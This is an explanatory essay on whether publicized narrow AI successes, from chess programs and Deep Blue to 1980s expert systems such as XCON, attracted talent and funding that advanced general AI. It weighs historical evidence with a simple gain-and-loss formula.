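# Do Marketable Narrow AI Successes Advance the Field by Attracting Talent and Funding?

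## The argument, the objection and how to test them

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that performs one task, or a small family of tasks, and cannot apply its skill to unrelated ones. A chess program is the usual example. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), could learn and perform most of the intellectual tasks that people can. Over the past few decades, narrow programs have beaten world champions at chess and Go, won a television quiz and served as conversational companions. Some of these programs made a great deal of money, while others brought only publicity.

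Some people who care about general AI argue that marketable narrow successes help it indirectly, because publicity and sales bring researchers, students and money into AI, and some of that talent and money ends up advancing general methods. Others object that the newcomers build whatever customers will buy and know little about the field's hard problems. Some newcomers also dismiss general AI as a goal or dismiss concern about its risks.

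### Narrow achievements and general methods

The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) gives as examples of narrow AI image recognition software, chess programs, the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Each excels in its own domain but cannot transfer what it learned there to others. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the contrasting term, AGI, to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, one of Burnell and Yamamori's co-authors, independently coined the term in 2001.

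Researchers have since proposed more definitions of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive abilities. This definition leaves out economic value, so a product's sales don't count toward meeting it.

Generality also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" and propose five levels instead. Levels make sense for the leading chatbots, which write code, translate and do mathematics, and so are no longer narrow. Yet on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, where 100% means AGI, OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 scored 27% and its GPT-5 of 2025 scored 57%, though stronger models have come out since.

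A narrow achievement can rest on a fairly general method. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as superhuman at Go and "not competent at anything else". Its successor AlphaZero mastered chess and shogi as well as Go. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still classes AlphaZero as narrow, because it learned through more than five million games against itself and did not generalize from one game to another. That is a fair description of the trained program, but the training procedure worked on three different games.

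*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, arranges the field's methods along this line from specific to general. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is near the specific end. It searched ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions using chess-specific knowledge. Self-play methods, in which a program produces its own training examples by playing against itself, are near the general end.

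The distinction matters for any test of the indirect argument because a success can advance general AI directly if the method behind it is general, even if it attracts no recruits. Crediting that advance to the publicity would be a mistake.

### From publicity to progress

The indirect argument holds only if all four of its steps do: a success gets noticed, the attention brings people and money into the field, some of both reach general methods, and what they add there outweighs the harm the influx does to people already working in the field.

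A visible success is an AI achievement that the public, investors or governments notice, whatever its scientific value. The inflow is the researchers, students and money that enter AI after it, and the spillover is the part of the inflow that helps work on general methods. Diversion is the movement of people or money already in the field away from general methods and toward whatever sells.

A short exchange on the forum LessWrong contains both the argument and the objection. It appears in the comments on a post by forum member Raemon (2018), *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, which passed on the views of Andrew Critch, founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and urged readers to expect general AI sooner than they had. One commenter was unsure, because progress since early 2016 looked mostly incremental and might be another temporary boom that would fade once researchers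 had made the easy advances. The same commenter allowed that AI might speed up science in general, which might in turn speed up AI.

Another commenter replied with what they called a much more direct argument, that incremental progress determines how much money goes into AI and how many programmers study it. AI could now solve many more tasks, so the field had become permanently larger, which raised the chance of innovations of every kind. The commenter added that growing optimism would make people more ambitious.

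The replier argued that "AI" may be too broad a category. Demand for web developers is huge, but as far as the replier knew, it had not produced more academics studying models of computation, although both fields are part of computer science. Similarly, the boom might bring in many people to build models for particular customers "without increasing the number of people working on AGI much". The replier added that excitement followed by disillusionment had led to AI winters before, when funding and interest fell.

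Nobody in the exchange offered numbers. The website comparison works well when the product is far removed from the general method, since a web developer doesn't need the theory of computation. It is weaker when the product is the general method itself, sold commercially, as with chatbots that run on broadly capable language models. The other side's use of "permanently" is questionable, given the history of AI winters.

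There is decent evidence that attention draws people into a field, though it comes from science at large. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, examined 405 prizes and more than 11,000 research topics. They matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline whose growth had been statistically indistinguishable from its own in the ten years before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had gained about 37% more new entrants than their matches, and 47% more star scientists. In a subsample with US National Institutes of Health records, differences in funding did not explain the growth, so recognition seems able to draw people even when it brings no extra grants.

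Jin and colleagues call the link statistical, not causal, and only 60% of the prizewinning topics grew more than the topics they were matched with. More importantly here, the newcomers they counted went to the topic that had won the prize. If AI works the same way, a famous chess program will mostly attract people to work on chess programs.

That is roughly the worry behind the third link, and the field's history gives it some support. Nilsson (1995) recalls in *Eye on the Prize* that AI researchers first aimed to build programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, then shifted towards "performance programs", which were highly competent in one small area. Nilsson thought the field was about to return to general programs, which would use the specialized ones as tools, much as people do. The field did eventually return to them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*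 (2025) says that specialization like Deep Blue's made progress tractable, and it describes a clear recent trend towards general-purpose systems. Neither account settles whether the decades of narrow work helped bring about that return or delayed it.

### The first-step fallacy

People often defend narrow successes with a different argument, that each one is a first step towards general AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and a joke about it compares it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, also treats the argument as a fallacy. It assumes that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress towards general intelligence.

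Early AI researchers did reason this way about chess. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 60s had an explicit faith that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have got to the core of human intellectual behavior. Computers reached world-champion level at chess in 1997 without getting to that core.

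None of this defeats the indirect argument, which doesn't depend on a continuum. Even if every line of a winning chess program is useless outside chess, a student who reads about the match may take up computer science and, ten years later, work on learning algorithms that have nothing to do with chess. Conversely, someone could believe in the continuum and still think that drawing crowds to the field does more harm than good.

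Even if the continuum is an illusion, belief in it can still attract people and money. Mitchell describes how researchers name tests after the skill they hope to measure, such as "reading comprehension", and how headlines then announce that computers read better than people, even though the test covers only a limited version of the skill. An investor drawn in by such a headline still adds funding, but is likely to leave on discovering what the program cannot do.

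### Counting gains and losses

The last link of the chain, that the gains exceed the costs, is a matter of arithmetic, and a simple formula makes it easier to see what one would have to know:

net gain = N·s·q − d·I − r·(1−d)·I

N is the number of recruits the success brings in, and s is the share of them who reach work on general methods. Each of those produces q times as much as an established researcher. I is the number of established researchers already working on general methods, and d is the share who leave for marketable work. The remaining (1−d)·I stay but lose a fraction r of their output to training the newcomers and reviewing their papers. The unit of output is the researcher-equivalent, which is what one established researcher produces over the same period.

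Here is an example with invented numbers. A thousand recruits arrive, and those who reach general methods are half as productive as established researchers (q = 0.5). Ten percent of the 200 established researchers leave, a loss of 20 researcher-equivalents. The remaining 180 lose 5% of their output, which is another 9, so the total loss is 29. If the share of recruits who reach general methods (s) is 5%, those fifty recruits add 25, for a net loss of 4. If s is 10%, a hundred recruits add 50, for a net gain of 21. The break-even share is 29 / (1,000 × 0.5), or 5.8%.

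The share of recruits who never work on general methods is 95% in the losing case and 90% in the winning case, so the two booms would look almost the same to an observer. The forum objection, that most newcomers will build things for customers, can therefore be true whether or not the boom advances the field, and a large number of recruits doesn't settle the question either.

The break-even share is also sensitive to the other terms. Halving q to 0.25 doubles it to 11.6%. If q is 0.5 but 20% of the established researchers leave, it rises to 9.6%.

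Research on scientific careers gives a rough idea of plausible values, and it suggests a q below 1 for people who come from other fields. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* that changing direction carries a penalty across fields, career stages and funding contexts. The penalty is a drop in the impact of the new work, and it grows the further a researcher moves from earlier topics (Physics World, *Thinking of switching research fields?*, 2025). It therefore matters where an AI boom's recruits come from, since statistics is closer to AI than history is.

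The minus sign in front of d is more open to question because it treats every departure as a loss. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed machine-learning researchers through the shift to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Those who held rigidly to their earlier topics kept up their output, but their work tended to be less influential. If a visible success shows that an old approach is no longer productive, some of the researchers who seem to have been diverted have moved for good reason.

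For r, the evidence of strain comes from reviewing. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, found that reviewers' confidence in their reviews fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. They list an influx of new reviewers as one of several likely causes. Confidence is only a proxy for lost output, and r probably also rises with N, although the two are separate in the formula.

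A dismissive recruit, meaning a newcomer who rejects general AI as a goal or rejects concern about its risks, affects the sum differently depending on which of these it is. Rejecting the goal keeps a person away from general methods and so lowers s. Someone who wants general AI and merely thinks the risks overblown may go straight to work on it and count in full. (The formula scores progress alone; some people think faster progress towards general AI unwelcome in itself.)

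### What would have happened anyway

N is the hardest term to measure. It should include only the recruits who came *because of* the success, but the records include everyone who came. The difference is the counterfactual, meaning the funding and recruitment that AI would have had without the success. In the invented example with s at 10%, suppose 400 of the thousand recruits would have entered AI regardless. Only the other 600 then count toward N. They add 30 researcher-equivalents, and if nothing else changes, the net gain drops from 21 to 1.

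Even complete figures might not show that a success caused an inflow of talent and funding, because the two often share a cause. Plaat recounts that most games researchers considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games until 2013, when graphics processors had become powerful enough for a simple network to learn Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The same processors made neural networks attractive for many other purposes, so many people might well have entered the field without the Atari result. A rise in enrolments after a famous win is therefore weak evidence that the win caused it, and weaker still if enrolments were already rising.

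Jin and colleagues dealt with this by matching each prizewinning topic with similar ones that won nothing. AI can't be matched this way because there is no similar field without its famous victories. The available substitutes are rougher: the trend before the event, neighboring fields over the same years, countries where a win got more or less attention, and documents in which a funder or a recruit gives reasons. These stated reasons are the most direct evidence but also the easiest to embellish.

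The formula covers a single period, so it leaves out a funding cut some years later that drives out both recruits and established researchers. It also omits tools and hardware that outlast the boom, which may matter more than the people. Cheap processors, for example, stay useful after the company that ordered them has failed.

An average such as q also fails to capture the rare recruit whose idea outweighs the work of the other 999. It is uncertain how often switching fields produces such people. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that doctoral students who had changed discipline were less likely than others to finish their degrees, and no more likely to stand out in the number of papers they published or in citations. This is evidence against the idea that being outsiders makes newcomers brilliant, but a larger intake could still contain more brilliant people.

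Nobody knows the value of every term in the formula for any real episode, so the cases, from chess programs to chatbots, have to be judged on four questions. Did students, experienced researchers, private investment or government money arrive after the success, or only press coverage? Would they have come anyway, given what was already happening in computing and in the field? Did they go to general methods, to products, or to more programs of the kind that had just succeeded? How did they affect the general methods and the people already working on them?

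## Chess programs from the 1950s to Deep Blue

Researchers were writing about chess programs before the term "artificial intelligence" existed, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a heavily publicized match. Chess therefore provides both a long record of narrow work and a famous success for testing whether such successes advance the field by attracting talent and funding.

### Why chess

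The mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess in 1950. He thought the problem might have no practical importance, but hoped that a solution would "act as a wedge in attacking other problems" (quoted in Bloomfield and Vurdubakis, 2008, *IBM's Chess Players*). Chess appealed to him because its moves and goal are sharply defined, and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard (Ensmenger, 2011, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*). Most people also believed that good chess required thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

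Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of AI's founders, insisted in 1958 that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons. They valued computer chess as an attempt to simulate human thought.

In the mid-1960s, the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using a physics institute's expensive computer for chess. He called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. The physicists kept complaining, and Kronrod eventually lost his directorship. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", explained the analogy in a talk. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) imagined someone telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 to study elephants because they are far more useful than fruit flies. Morgan could have answered that fruit flies produce a new generation in two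 weeks, live by the thousand in a bottle and cost little to feed.

Geneticists studied fruit flies to learn laws of inheritance that also apply to other species, not to breed better flies. By this reasoning, a chess program is worth building for what people can learn from it about intelligence, and its playing strength matters only as a sign that its makers have learned something.

### How a program chooses a move

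An average chess game lasts 84 plies (a ply is one move by one player), with about 38 legal moves available at each. The number of possible games of that length is 38 to the 84th power, which has 133 digits. No computer can examine them all, so a program looks a limited number of plies ahead and estimates which player has the better position at that point.

The program starts by building a tree of White's possible moves, Black's possible replies to each, and so on down to the chosen depth. It then scores the positions at the ends of the branches with an evaluation function. A simple one counts a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, and adds something for well-placed pieces. Positive totals favor White and negative ones favor Black.

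The minimax algorithm carries these scores back up the tree. The program gives each position where it is Black's turn the lowest score among its continuations, on the assumption that Black will choose that continuation, and gives each position where it is White's turn the highest. Once the scores reach the current position, each available move has a value, and a program playing White makes the move with the highest value.

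Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has three replies to each. The replies to A score +3, +5 and +4, so A is worth +3, because Black will choose the lowest score. The first reply to B scores −1, so B can't be worth more than −1, and the program can reject it without looking at the other two replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves work without lowering the value of the move that minimax finds. According to an essay from the Computer History Museum, it can cut the effective number of moves per ply from 38 to about 6. Looking six plies ahead then takes about 47,000 positions instead of 3 billion.

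Stopping the search at a fixed depth can also make a program misjudge a position. If the search ends just after White's queen takes a pawn, the program counts White a pawn ahead, even if Black can capture the queen on the next move. Programmers call this the horizon effect and reduce it by extending the search until the series of captures ends.

People don't search exhaustively when they play chess. In 1938 the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud, and Hoekenga (2007) reports in *Mind over Machine* that masters and grandmasters examined no more possibilities than the players just below them, but better ones. Shannon expected exhaustive search to play slowly and badly. He wanted programs to work more like people, discarding unpromising moves at once and following the few that remained, and most early programmers took that advice.

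Selective chess programs, which discard moves by rule of thumb, sometimes reject a brilliant sacrifice because it looks like a blunder. Alpha-beta pruning avoids this risk by dropping a move only when the scores prove that it cannot matter. In the 1960s, a Moscow program that relied on exhaustive search, or brute force, beat a selective American program in a match by telegraph. After the brute-force program Chess 4.0 won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, according to Ensmenger, programmers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

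Brute-force programs also improved whenever computers got faster. If each extra ply multiplies the work by about six, a machine six times as fast can look one ply further. Tech Monitor gives a rule of thumb from the period that a fivefold increase in hardware was worth 200 rating points. A player with a 200-point advantage wins about three games in four. Programs therefore grew stronger every few years, even without new ideas.

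The rule can't have held up to Deep Blue's speed. Belle, a Bell Labs machine that reached master level in 1983 with a rating of 2,200, examined about 160,000 positions a second, and Deep Blue examined 200 million. By the rule, that 1,250-fold difference should have put Deep Blue near 3,100, well above Kasparov's 2,820, yet their match was close. Six games are too few to establish a rating, but by then added speed was probably raising ratings by less than it had before.

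Deep Blue also relied on human knowledge more than "brute force" suggests. Its evaluation function weighed up to 8,000 features of a position, and IBM's team set most of them by hand with help from grandmasters. The machine was only about twice as fast in 1997 as when it lost to Kasparov in 1996, and Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought the biggest improvement was in its evaluation function.

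### How tournaments steered the research

Ensmenger argues that researchers favored chess over checkers, Nim and Go, which also have clear rules, largely because chess already had a notation that turned old games into data, a literature of openings and endings, a rating system and regular tournaments. A researcher could test a change to a program against all of these and report the improvement as a number. Researchers working on language or deductive reasoning had nothing comparable.

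Such numbers were most useful when AI was in trouble. In the 1970s the Lighthill Report, a harsh British review of the field, led to funding cuts, while chess programs kept winning. AI researchers also used chess programs against critics. After Dreyfus mocked a program that had lost to a ten-year-old, they arranged a game between him and a newer program, MacHack. Dreyfus, who had never claimed to play well, lost. Researchers cited the result for years, although it had no bearing on his philosophical criticism.

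Tournaments rewarded wins, and only programs using minimax won reliably, so researchers kept refining the parts of that algorithm. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize narrowed their aim further by offering $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Ensmenger writes that "computers got much better at chess, but increasingly no one much cared," and concludes that the pursuit of wins produced little fundamental theory and distracted researchers from methods that would have carried over to other problems.

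The evidence for this claim of diversion is stronger for computer chess than for AI as a whole. Ensmenger shows that selective search lost its following among chess programmers, but doesn't count the researchers who would otherwise have worked on general methods. According to the Computer History Museum's essay, deep search was already declining as a theme of AI in the 1980s, when companies took up expert systems (programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists). By 1997, chess programs had become largely irrelevant to the wider field. This limits the period in which chess could have diverted many researchers from other work in AI.

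### McCarthy's fruit-fly races

McCarthy, who had advised the students behind one of the first competent chess programs, made a similar complaint. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a review of a book on computer chess that appeared in *Science* a month after Deep Blue's victory, compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if researchers had concentrated since 1910 on breeding racing fruit flies. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". In a later introduction to AI, McCarthy (2007) blamed both commerce and competition for displacing the science. The 1989 talk had already divided the computer-chess community into "sportsmen and businessmen", the businessmen being those who made chess machines for sale. Neither group had much reason to publish how its programs worked.

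According to the 1997 review, chess programmers gave up having programs select promising moves and had them examine every move instead. An early Soviet program could reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position, while later programs rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyze each before considering how they interact. McCarthy wrote that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as before, but there would be too many moves for programs to search deeply.

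McCarthy proposed keeping the tournaments but limiting the computers. If every program had one second per move on a machine of the same design, a program might win through better ideas but not through faster hardware.

Go supports part of this diagnosis, because the brute-force methods that worked in chess did not transfer even to another board game. They failed for decades at Go, which allows up to 361 moves in a position. McCarthy predicted less accurately what Go would need. He wrote in the review that dividing the board was "absolutely necessary", but AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol although nobody had programmed it to divide the board. The abandoned lines of research might have taught a great deal, or some of them might have led nowhere.

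McCarthy's review also suggests that fame did not make chess easier to fund as science. In the 1970s he explained to a program manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, how a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to pattern recognition in general. The manager accepted the point but asked that the student's dissertation not acknowledge the agency's support. McCarthy suspected that big companies found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research.

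### Deep Blue as a marketing event

IBM entered computer chess by hiring people who were already working on it. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu began the project in 1985 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, working alone at first. IBM hired Hsu and a collaborator, Murray Campbell, in 1989. Their machine lost 4–2 to Kasparov in February 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in New York in May 1997.

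According to PR News' *Deep Blue Publicity Roll to Continue?*, a publicist who worked on the rematch said IBM's main reason for holding it was the interest the company expected it to generate. More than 300 journalists obtained accreditation, late-night comedians joked about the machine, and *Newsweek* put the match on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand". Deep Blue remained famous after the match. HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000) reported that it had become the first computer to earn a Q Score, a rating that advertisers use to measure a celebrity's appeal. Hoekenga adds that the survey put it on a par with Batman.

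IBM spent about $5 million on staging the rematch, according to Shenoy's *Kasparov Lost To Ibms Deep Blue Supercomputer*. Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM estimated the free publicity at over $250 million for the 1996 match and $500 million for the rematch. IBM's share price also rose by more than $10 to a record. These figures imply that the rematch returned a hundred times its cost, which is too generous because publicity is not revenue and the $5 million probably leaves out years of salaries and chip design. But even if IBM overestimated the publicity tenfold, it would have been worth $50 million, and the rematch would still look like a bargain.

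Little of this publicity went to AI by name. On its website for the match, IBM said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997) objected in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?* that the machine's main algorithm was alpha-beta minimax with an evaluation function, which deserved to be called AI if any technique did. Korf argued that unkept promises had tainted the term, so a company wanting favorable publicity would avoid it. Many newspaper readers probably connected the match with thinking machines anyway, but IBM did little to attract people to AI by denying that Deep Blue used it.

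Accounts differ on what became of the machine. PR News reported in May 1997 that IBM was reconfiguring it for an unnamed buyer who had paid more than $1 million, but IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's own history, says that it went to the Smithsonian museum. Ensmenger says that IBM took it apart immediately after the match and never explained its workings to researchers' satisfaction. However, three members of the team later published a description of the system.

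The team broke up as well. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* says that IBM moved its members to other duties, and that Hsu, Campbell and Joseph Hoane shared the Fredkin Prize. By the time the description of Deep Blue was published (Hoane and Hsu, 2001), Hoane had left IBM for Sandbridge Technologies and Hsu had left for the computer maker Compaq.

None of these accounts gives evidence that the match brought AI more students or research grants. The only research money they mention is the winner's prize of $700,000, which IBM put up, won, and assigned to its own research. This omission proves little, since none of the accounts was meant to count enrolments or grants. But IBM's history claims benefits as remote as the rise of Indian chess stars, who trained with computers, and a wave of new AI researchers would have been a more obvious benefit to include. If enrolments did rise in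 the late 1990s, the internet boom would be at least as likely a cause as the match.

### The case for chess

Search techniques are the strongest evidence that work on chess advanced AI. Korf points out that researchers developed heuristic search, one of the earliest AI methods, primarily for problems such as chess. In *A Gamut of Games*, Schaeffer (2001) calls computer games one of the most successful and visible results of AI research, and lists further improvements to search: deepening it one step at a time, storing positions already analyzed, and dividing the work among many processors. Programmers shared such techniques at tournaments, so competition did not always hinder openness in the way McCarthy believed.

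Search is now used throughout computing, and game-playing programs based on machine learning still rely on it. Only part of this is due to chess research. The A* algorithm, which navigation apps use to find routes, came out of work on a robot named Shakey.

IBM claims that Deep Blue's parallel design helped with financial modeling, drug research and later supercomputers, and that the experience led the company to found a Deep Computing Institute in 1999. These are mostly benefits to computing in general. Campbell said in IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today* that the great increase in AI's capabilities since 1997 came mostly from machine learning, which was not how Deep Blue won the match.

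Chess also gave AI the unambiguous goal of beating the world champion, and anyone could follow the programs' progress toward it. Few other parts of AI could offer the public anything so clear.

### Who came, and where they went

Chess brought people to computers, but mainly as hobbyists. In the 1960s employers looked for chess players when they hired programmers, but they used chess only to choose among applicants, so most of the people they hired would presumably have gone into computing anyway. In the late 1970s home computers let thousands of amateurs take up computer chess as a hobby. Microchess, a program that fit in 1,024 bytes of memory, was the first software package for home computers to sell more than 50,000 copies. The hobbyists added to the number of people involved, but the only work they are known to have produced is hundreds more chess programs.

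Hsu is the clearest case of a visible success attracting talent. Hoekenga names Belle, the celebrated Bell Labs chess computer, as a major inspiration for Hsu, a gifted engineer who went on to build a better one. He entered a topic that had already succeeded, like the newcomers drawn to prizewinning topics in the study by Jin and colleagues. Chess also drew some talent away from general methods. Gerald Tesauro, a machine learning specialist known for a neural-network backgammon program, apparently helped tune Deep Blue's evaluation function, though this probably didn't divert him for long.

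The 1997 victory brought IBM attention and probably sales, but there is no sign that it brought talent or funding to AI. The project can't have done much harm to work on general methods either, since IBM's core team had only five members. The earlier decades are harder to judge, because nobody knows how many researchers worked on chess or what else they would have done. Their work produced techniques of lasting use, but alpha-beta pruning dates from the 1950s, when computers still played chess badly and there was no victory to publicize. The techniques therefore support the case for studying chess, but do little to show that winning in public was valuable.

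## Expert systems and the boom of the 1980s

Expert systems apply specialists' rules to narrow problems such as diagnosing an infection. They had paying customers, unlike chess programs, which won publicity for AI but were useful to few companies. In the 1980s expert systems drew companies, governments and thousands of newcomers into AI. By the end of the decade much of the money was leaving, and the field entered an AI winter.

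### How an expert system reasons

AI's founders had looked for general methods of reasoning. By the 1970s, many researchers had concluded that such methods achieved little without extensive knowledge, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, kept the knowledge needed manageable by automating the work of specialists. His group's Dendral program worked out the structure of chemical compounds, and its Mycin program diagnosed blood infections.

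An expert system has two parts. The knowledge base holds if-then rules, and the inference engine applies them to the facts of a case. An invented system for ailing house plants might contain three rules:

- If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, then the roots are rotting.
- If the roots are rotting and the pot has no drainage hole, then move the plant to another pot.
- If the roots are rotting and the pot has a drainage hole, then water the plant less often.

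Suppose the owner reports yellow leaves, wet soil and a pot without a hole. In forward chaining, the program starts from these facts. They satisfy the first rule, so it adds "the roots are rotting" to its list of facts. The new fact satisfies the second rule, and the program recommends another pot.

Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion, here that the plant needs another pot. The program finds the rule that would establish this and checks its conditions. It has not yet established whether the roots are rotting, so it applies the first rule and prompts the owner for details about the leaves and the soil.

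Knowledge engineers interviewed specialists to get the rules, then ran the system on test cases. When it gave a wrong answer, they traced the chain of rules back to the mistake and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

Because the rules are separate from the inference engine, the same engine can be used for another subject. Feigenbaum's group took the medical rules out of Mycin and kept the rest as Emycin, a "shell" that other people could fill with their own rules. In this respect, expert systems used a more general method than Deep Blue's evaluation function, which was specific to chess.

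The generality was worth less than it seemed. As Senator (2026) points out in *Implications for AI Research*, most of the cost of an expert system lay in acquiring the knowledge, and rules about house plants are no help with infections. Only the less expensive part of a system could be reused for a new subject. Expert systems also couldn't learn, and they gave unreliable answers at or beyond the edge of what their rules covered, a weakness researchers called brittleness.

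### XCON and its savings

The most famous commercial success was R1, later renamed XCON. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It turned a customer's requirements for a DEC VAX computer into a configuration the factory could build. Its first version had 480 rules. Almost every textbook or magazine article on expert systems explained that XCON had cut months from delivery times by making a long review and testing process unnecessary.

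DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Some accounts give $40 million as the total over six years, which is less than $7 million a year. The rules needed constant upkeep, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year (an assumed figure), upkeep came to about $6 million a year. That would be a small share of the savings DEC reported, but most of the savings under the lower estimate. A company with fewer orders to process than DEC could easily have lost money on such a system.

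XCON also shows how research funding can benefit later products. McDermott wrote its rules in a specialized language that other researchers had developed with DARPA funds, years before any company profited from the language.

### Who paid, and for what

Researchers founded many of the new companies themselves. Feigenbaum co-founded three, McDermott founded the Carnegie Group, and MIT's AI researchers started two makers of Lisp machines, expensive workstations for running Lisp, the language most AI researchers programmed in. Peter Hart, one of the inventors of the A* route-finding algorithm, recalled that a new expert-system company seemed to form every week. *AI Emerges From the Shadows* (Shaw, 1983) gave a lower estimate at the time, just over 20 new AI companies in two years, though the pace may have picked up afterwards.

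Established companies spent more than the start-ups. IBM, General Electric, General Motors and others built systems for their own use, and Senator gives the usual estimate of commercial investment in 1985 as about $1 billion. Nearly all of this money was for products, and most of it went to companies' own AI departments. That helps explain why the business of selling expert systems never grew very large, as an industry analyst of the period recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories*.

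Governments also added money. In 1981 Japan's trade ministry set aside $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could converse, translate and reason. Feigenbaum led a campaign to persuade Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, unless the government invested heavily in expert systems. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Britain responded to Japan with the £350 million Alvey programme, and European countries set up a joint programme called ESPRIT.

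These totals overstate what AI research received, because the programmes also paid for work on hardware such as chips and supercomputers. By 1985 Strategic Computing had spent $100 million on 92 projects, many of them in industry. That is roughly $50 million a year, compared with the billion that companies were spending. DARPA had also promised Congress military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case, so researchers could not use even this money for whatever interested them.

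The influx of people into AI is easiest to see at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). About 800 researchers attended the first one in 1980, according to *AAAI-86* by Mazzetti, Tenenbaum and colleagues. Stone (1987) reported in *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* that some 5,100 people came six years later, and that 110 exhibitors filled 80,000 square feet. Many of them had come to buy or sell. Mazzetti and colleagues, who helped run the association, thought most of its members were mainly interested in engineering and applications.

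Research grew as well. The AAAI conference received about 370 papers in 1984 (AAAI 1985) and 817 in 1986 (Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues 1986). The 1986 organizers rejected papers that only implemented existing technology, but still accepted 187, up from 69 in 1984. Some of the increase came from a new engineering track, but Senator found that the organizers had classified only 18 of that track's papers as applications. Some of the talent and funding the boom attracted, or the work they stimulated, therefore went into research of some kind.

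AI would have grown without the boom, though probably less. Membership of the main computing society's special interest group on AI had already risen from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year. American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, more than six times as many as a decade earlier. Attendance at AAAI's conference then grew by about 36% a year until 1986. These measures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the boom sped up growth that was already well under way.

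Rivalry with Japan looks like the more immediate cause of the government programmes. XCON's success presumably made Feigenbaum's case easier to believe, but the American and British programmes followed Japan's announcement. A Japanese plan for some other kind of computing might have prompted a similar response.

### The 1984 panel on the "dark ages"

At AAAI's 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, Drew McDermott of Yale organized a panel on whether the boom would end badly. The transcript appeared as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). McDermott described deep unease among researchers with more than about four years in AI, and sketched a worst case for five years later. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles didn't drive, and Japan's government would give up on computing. Every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would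 be able to get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people were already calling this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

Drew McDermott thought even a milder version unlikely. He wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried about what the boom was already doing to research. A DARPA official had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Schank replied that the shortage would be hard to fix while companies were offering people so much to become developers, since the agency couldn't raise salaries. He said that fewer and fewer people were working on the hard problems, and that newcomers might come to think that a PhD "means building another expert system".

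Schank had begun this complaint the year before in *The Current State Of AI*, where he compared such theses to the linguistics doctorates that students earned by applying the latest grammatical theory to their native language. He considered adding rules about another subject, such as paint production, to be applied AI and not science. In his view, a program that didn't learn was not AI at all, which ruled out expert systems as they then existed. John McCarthy warned in his 1983 message as AAAI's president, *AI Needs More Emphasis on Basic Research*, that too few people were doing basic research.

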